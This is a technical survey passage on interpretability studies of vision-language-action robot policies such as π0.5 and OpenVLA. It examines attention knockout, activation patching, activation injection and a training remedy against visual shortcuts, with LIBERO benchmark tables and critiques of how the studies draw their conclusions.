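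### Cutting a route with attention knockout

An attention layer calculates the weight αₖ of each token k from a score sₖ. A knockout adds a mask Mₖ to the score:

αₖ = exp(sₖ + Mₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + Mⱼ)

A mask of 0 leaves a token's attention score unchanged, and a mask of −∞ sets its attention weight to zero. Because the weights must sum to 1, a knockout also increases the weights on the remaining tokens. For example, suppose an action token's attention weights are 0.5 on the image, 0.3 on the instruction and 0.2 on other action tokens. Blocking the instruction raises the weight on the image to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 and the weight on the other action tokens to 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

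In VLA-Trace, Shi and colleagues applied knockouts to π0.5 and OpenVLA as follows:

1. Divide the tokens into image, text and action tokens.
2. Choose which group can no longer read which other group, and in which layers.
3. Run the task in closed loop with the mask in place, leaving the inputs and the network's weights unchanged.
4. Compare the success rate with that of the unmasked policy.

They cut routes at two stages. Each model first processes the image and text, then generates the action from the result. During the first stage, π0.5's image and text tokens can attend to each other. In OpenVLA, each token can attend only to those before it, and the text comes after the image, so text tokens can attend to image tokens but not vice versa. The table shows success rates over 200 runs per suite, with each cut applied in every layer.

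| Model and cut | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: none | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5: action can't read image | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| π0.5: action can't read text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| π0.5: image and text can't read each other | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| π0.5: image and text can't read each other, action can't read text | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
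| OpenVLA: none | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA: action can't read image | 44.0% | 32.5% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| OpenVLA: action can't read text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA: no access to the image before action generation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 needs the instruction to choose the task, it still succeeded in 96.5% of runs when its action tokens could not attend to the text. The instruction must therefore have reached the action tokens through the image tokens, which had already attended to the text. When the image and text tokens could not attend to each other, success fell to 11.5%, close to chance, even though the action tokens could still attend to the text directly.

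Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language. The LIBERO-Goal results suggest instead that language has a large effect, most of which travels through the image tokens. Image and instruction are clearly separate at the input but not after a few layers.

OpenVLA shows the opposite pattern. It succeeded in 44.0% of LIBERO-Spatial runs even when its action tokens had no access to the image, presumably because the text tokens already contained visual information. This also makes the 0% success rate when the text was blocked hard to interpret, because blocking the text removes the instruction, the fixed question around it and any visual information stored in the text tokens. Any of these losses could have caused the failure.

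Blocking tokens that carry no meaning can reduce performance more than blocking the instruction. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 succeeded in 86.0% of runs when its action tokens could not read the words of the instruction, but in only 57.5% when they could not read the start marker and the line break. These two tokens may have collected information from the rest of the input. If all the text is blocked, the resulting loss therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the instruction.

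Cutting a route in a few neighbouring layers can show where in the network it matters. On LIBERO-Long, blocking π0.5's action tokens from the image around the most sensitive layer lowered success to 4%. OpenVLA's success fell to 0% when cuts to its text access or early image access covered any of several parts of the network. Shi and colleagues cut three, five or seven neighbouring layers at a time because information can bypass a single blocked layer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so what earlier layers added remains available to later ones.

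Another of the study's three main findings is that training on robot data changed the two models differently. It mostly reorganized π0.5's representation of text, and OpenVLA's representations of images and of images and text together. The evidence is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same examples. CKA involves no intervention, so it can't show whether these changes affected the robot's behaviour.

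The researchers also found that the policies produce movements that fit the scene but respond poorly to details of the instruction. When they painted over the target object in the colour of the background, π0.5's average success fell by 76 points. Changing the object's name in the instruction had uneven effects. Success fell from 75% to 30% when "frypan" replaced "moka pot", but only from 100% to 90% when "milk" replaced "butter". These rates alone don't show whether the robot went for the newly named object.

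### When a second cut repairs the first

In the table, π0.5 never succeeded on LIBERO-Long when attention between image and text tokens was blocked, but it succeeded in 71.5% of runs when attention from its action tokens to the text was blocked as well. Blocking more attention can't supply missing information, so the first block more likely caused unusual activations in the text tokens, which had always had access to the image in training. Those activations would have disrupted the action until the second block kept them from reaching the action tokens.

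If so, the 0% does not show that π0.5 needs the exchange between image and text for long tasks. Patching or masking can put a network into states that never occur naturally, just as a constant image gives a policy an input unlike anything in its training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may fail differently under knockout than it does naturally.

The double cut is easier to interpret because it blocks every path from the instruction to the action, so it should have about the same effect as giving the model no usable instruction. The next table compares it with three input-level tests of π0.5, including the empty-instruction test in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

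| How π0.5 lost its instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal routes cut (Shi and colleagues) | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| "Remain still" (DeRail) | 67.4% | 66.6% | 12.8% | 75.6% |
| Random letters or no text (Xie and Alanwar) | 76–79% | 62–72% | 7–12% | – |
| Empty instruction (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*) | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 56.6% |

In all four tests, π0.5 needs the instruction in LIBERO-Goal and can often do without it in LIBERO-Spatial. The results differ most on LIBERO-Object, where they range from 31.6% to about 70%. Different versions of the model may account for some of this range. The lowest figure is also less precise than one would expect from 500 runs, because each task used a single starting state.

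*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also tested other policies with empty instructions. In LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 100% with the correct instruction to 96.0% with an empty one, while SmolVLA's fell from 89.2% to zero. In the object requests described earlier, however, SmolVLA usually went to the scene's original target regardless of which object the user requested. If the two versions of SmolVLA behave alike, the policy needs an instruction but makes little use of its content.

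π0.5 also ignored negation. When the experimenters told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. Probes could still identify the type of prompt from each model's activations with over 99% accuracy, another case of information that a network encodes without acting on it.

### Restoring an activation

Knockout shows what fails without a route. Activation patching can show whether a particular activation is enough to bring back the effect of an input. To test a layer ℓ, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

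1. Run the model with the correct instruction and save the activation at layer ℓ, a_clean.
2. Run it with an altered instruction and measure the result, M.
3. Repeat the altered run, but put a_clean in place of the activation at layer ℓ and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Subtract the result of the altered run from that of the patched one.

The effect of the patch is

P(ℓ) = M(altered run with a_clean at ℓ) − M(altered run)

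Suppose M is the error in the predicted movement. If the error is 0.5 with the wrong instruction and 0.2 after the patch, then P = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The restored activation therefore carried information that improved the predicted movement.

Wulff and Cangelosi used this method to find where instructions affect the action generators of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general ones (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, and deleting the whole instruction.

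GR00T and π0.5 both responded weakly when the instruction was rephrased or named an absent object, and strongly when its directions were reversed or it was left empty. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. GR00T was more sensitive to changes in nouns than in verbs, while π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes in verbs.

The effects also appeared in different layers in the two models. In GR00T, they were concentrated in roughly the first ten of 32 layers, with peaks in layers 3, 5 and 7 for reversed directions. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and again after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the pattern in GR00T comes from its design, which lets the action generator read the instruction only at regular intervals. But the two models also differ in other ways.

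The results for π0.5 are less certain. Most of the layer-by-layer effects come from attribution patching, the gradient estimate, which had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact test in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate and the exact test had opposite signs.

The signs of the effects are confusing. By the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the correct activation reduces the error. Wulff and Cangelosi instead explain negative values in the last layers as cases where the wrong instruction may have brought the prediction closer to the demonstration. They suggest that later layers partly compensate for a disturbance in earlier ones, as researchers have observed in language models. Such compensation would also make a layer seem less important than it is. Until the signs are clear, the sizes of the effects are safer evidence than their signs.

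The choice of tasks matters too, because the scenes in LIBERO-Long usually reveal the task. The weak response to absent objects fits the input-level finding that policies neglect redundant instructions, but it doesn't show that they would also neglect the noun in LIBERO-Goal. Directions can be reversed only in instructions that contain a word such as "left", so the effect of reversing them comes from a different set of tasks than the other effects.

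The study also did not run the altered policies on a robot. It compared every prediction with the demonstration for the original instruction. A large effect from swapping "left" and "right" therefore shows that the words influence the predicted movement, but it does not show that the arm would go to the correct side.

### Choosing which tokens to patch

Patching results can depend even more on the token than on the layer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models that do not control robots. They showed the models pictures of objects with unexpected properties, such as a blue banana, and asked about the colour. Models that answered "yellow" had encoded the blue about as strongly as those that answered correctly.

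To find where the visual information affects the answer, they saved activations from a run with a normal yellow banana and patched them into the run with the blue one. Studies of language models commonly patch only the last token, from which the model produces its answer. Here, patching only that token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged and switched the answer from the blue image's to the normal image's in at most 1% of cases.

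Replacing the activations of all tokens at the same layer switched 60% to 84% of answers in this way, depending on the model. Replacing only the image tokens produced most or all of this effect, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. At that layer, information about the colour was still spread across many image tokens, where later layers could read it. Someone who patched only the last token would have concluded that the image hardly mattered.

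The robot studies found the information in different tokens, so no single position is always the correct one to patch. Image tokens carried the instruction in π0.5, whereas text tokens seem to have carried visual information in OpenVLA. Even a patch that covers every token needs a control for the disturbance it causes, such as a random change of the same size.

### Injecting a whole run

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* extends patching from single predictions to complete runs. The experimenters record a policy's activations H while it successfully performs task A. They then start task B in a different scene, with its own instruction, and at each step t overwrite the activations in the chosen layers:

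H_t (task B) ← H_t (task A)

If the activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the policy might look for a cup in the new scene. If they represented a movement towards fixed coordinates, the arm would repeat the path from task A. To distinguish these outcomes, the experimenters measure how similar each action's direction is to the actions recorded for A and for B, and calculate how often it is closer to A. They leave out steps where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less.

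| Policy | Run pairs | Success at task B | Actions closer to task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% |

The last column is more reliable for some policies than for others because it excludes near-ties, which make up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60.0% for X-VLA. For GR00T, near-ties make up 57.0% of steps when the experimenters compare the actions but 6.7% when they compare the gripper's velocity.

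The paper concludes that these policies store "motor programs" tied to absolute positions, which would explain why they fail when objects move. But the location of the injection weakens this argument. For π0.5, the experimenters overwrote all the action tokens in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action generator, which would be the last two layers, since the paper seems to number them from zero. Little computation remains after them, so the injected activations would largely determine the movement whatever the policy had learned, and the result would be much the same as replaying a recorded movement in a new scene.

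The experiment on a physical arm has the same problem. The experimenters injected activations from a block-stacking task while asking π0.5 to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the arm began stacking blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. With no injection, or a random one of the same size, the arm switched tasks in at most one trial per condition, so the effect was specific to the recorded task.

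They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With the injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position. The ordinary policy could therefore use the image to correct its aim, as π0.5 also did for short displacements in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. The injection shows that late activations encode a particular movement, but not that the policy normally chooses this movement regardless of where the object is.

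Injecting into different parts of a network is more informative. In SmolVLA, actions were closer to task A in 78.6% of the counted steps after injection into the action generator, but in only 25.6% after injection into the vision-language model. Injecting into the action generator sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting into the vision-language model mostly made it stall. When no instruction was given, other edits, made only at the instruction positions, restored the choice of goal in four of five policies. The paper takes these results as evidence that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action generator produces the movement.

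Another experiment gave π0.5 an empty instruction but injected the vision-language model's activations from a run with the correct instruction. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6% to 80%. The paper attributes the improvement to visual information. However, the knockouts showed that π0.5's image tokens normally take in information from the instruction, so the injected activations probably carried that information too. The activations from later in the run also came from images of an arm already on its way to the right object. Recording activations from the same images with an empty instruction could separate these explanations.

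### Training against a visual shortcut

Once researchers know where a shortcut enters a network, they can try to prevent it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created a shortcut by training policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. They tested each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. A policy goes to the requested bowl if it follows the instruction and to the other bowl if it follows the viewpoint.

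To trace the shortcut, they averaged the final activations of the action tokens for each training combination. For a crossed case with activation h, let c_task be the average for the requested task and c_view the average for the task that usually has this viewpoint. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_view‖) / ‖c_task − c_view‖

If h is 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_view, and the two averages are 4 units apart, then m = (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The positive value means the activation resembles the wrong task more than the correct one. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, policies with higher margins followed the viewpoint more often (rank correlation 0.83).

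They then cut the action tokens off from one source at a time, one layer at a time, and measured the change in m. In early layers, image tokens pushed the action towards the task suggested by the viewpoint. In later layers, the instruction and the other action tokens could push it back. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA, and weak or reversed in models that tended to follow the viewpoint. All the models had the same training data, so the data alone did not determine whether they used the shortcut.

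Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the shortcut harder to learn. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the average of the image tokens. The training signal from this classifier reaches the visual part of the network with its sign reversed, so that part learns to make the classifier fail. The total objective is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of its signal. The table shows averages over three training runs for the largest difference in viewpoint, without and with scrubbing.

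| Policy | Success, crossed viewpoint | Followed the viewpoint | Success, usual viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The gains were large for most policies, but scrubbing worked in only two of π0.5's three training runs and reduced its success with the usual viewpoint. SmolVLA had not followed the viewpoint before scrubbing but still improved, so scrubbing must have helped it in some other way. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by testing on crossed cases, so the measured gains may be somewhat too large.

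A physical robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and in training the colour of the cup and the background both predicted the side. When the experimenters reversed these cues, a version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model failed every trial without scrubbing and succeeded in every trial with it. This result comes from one trained policy per condition. Every experiment used only two tasks at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work with many.

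The classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but new probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image tokens, so scrubbing had not erased the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the visual signal kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more dependable guide to the action.

They also tried a simpler remedy, penalizing attention from action tokens to the image. They then measured how far the final activations moved when they swapped the instruction and when they swapped the viewpoint. With the penalty, swapping the instruction accounted for over 90% of the combined movement in every model they evaluated. But π0 followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed runs and succeeded in only 3%. The swaps used only the first image of each run, so a policy could do well on this measure and still go to the wrong bowl once the arm began to move.
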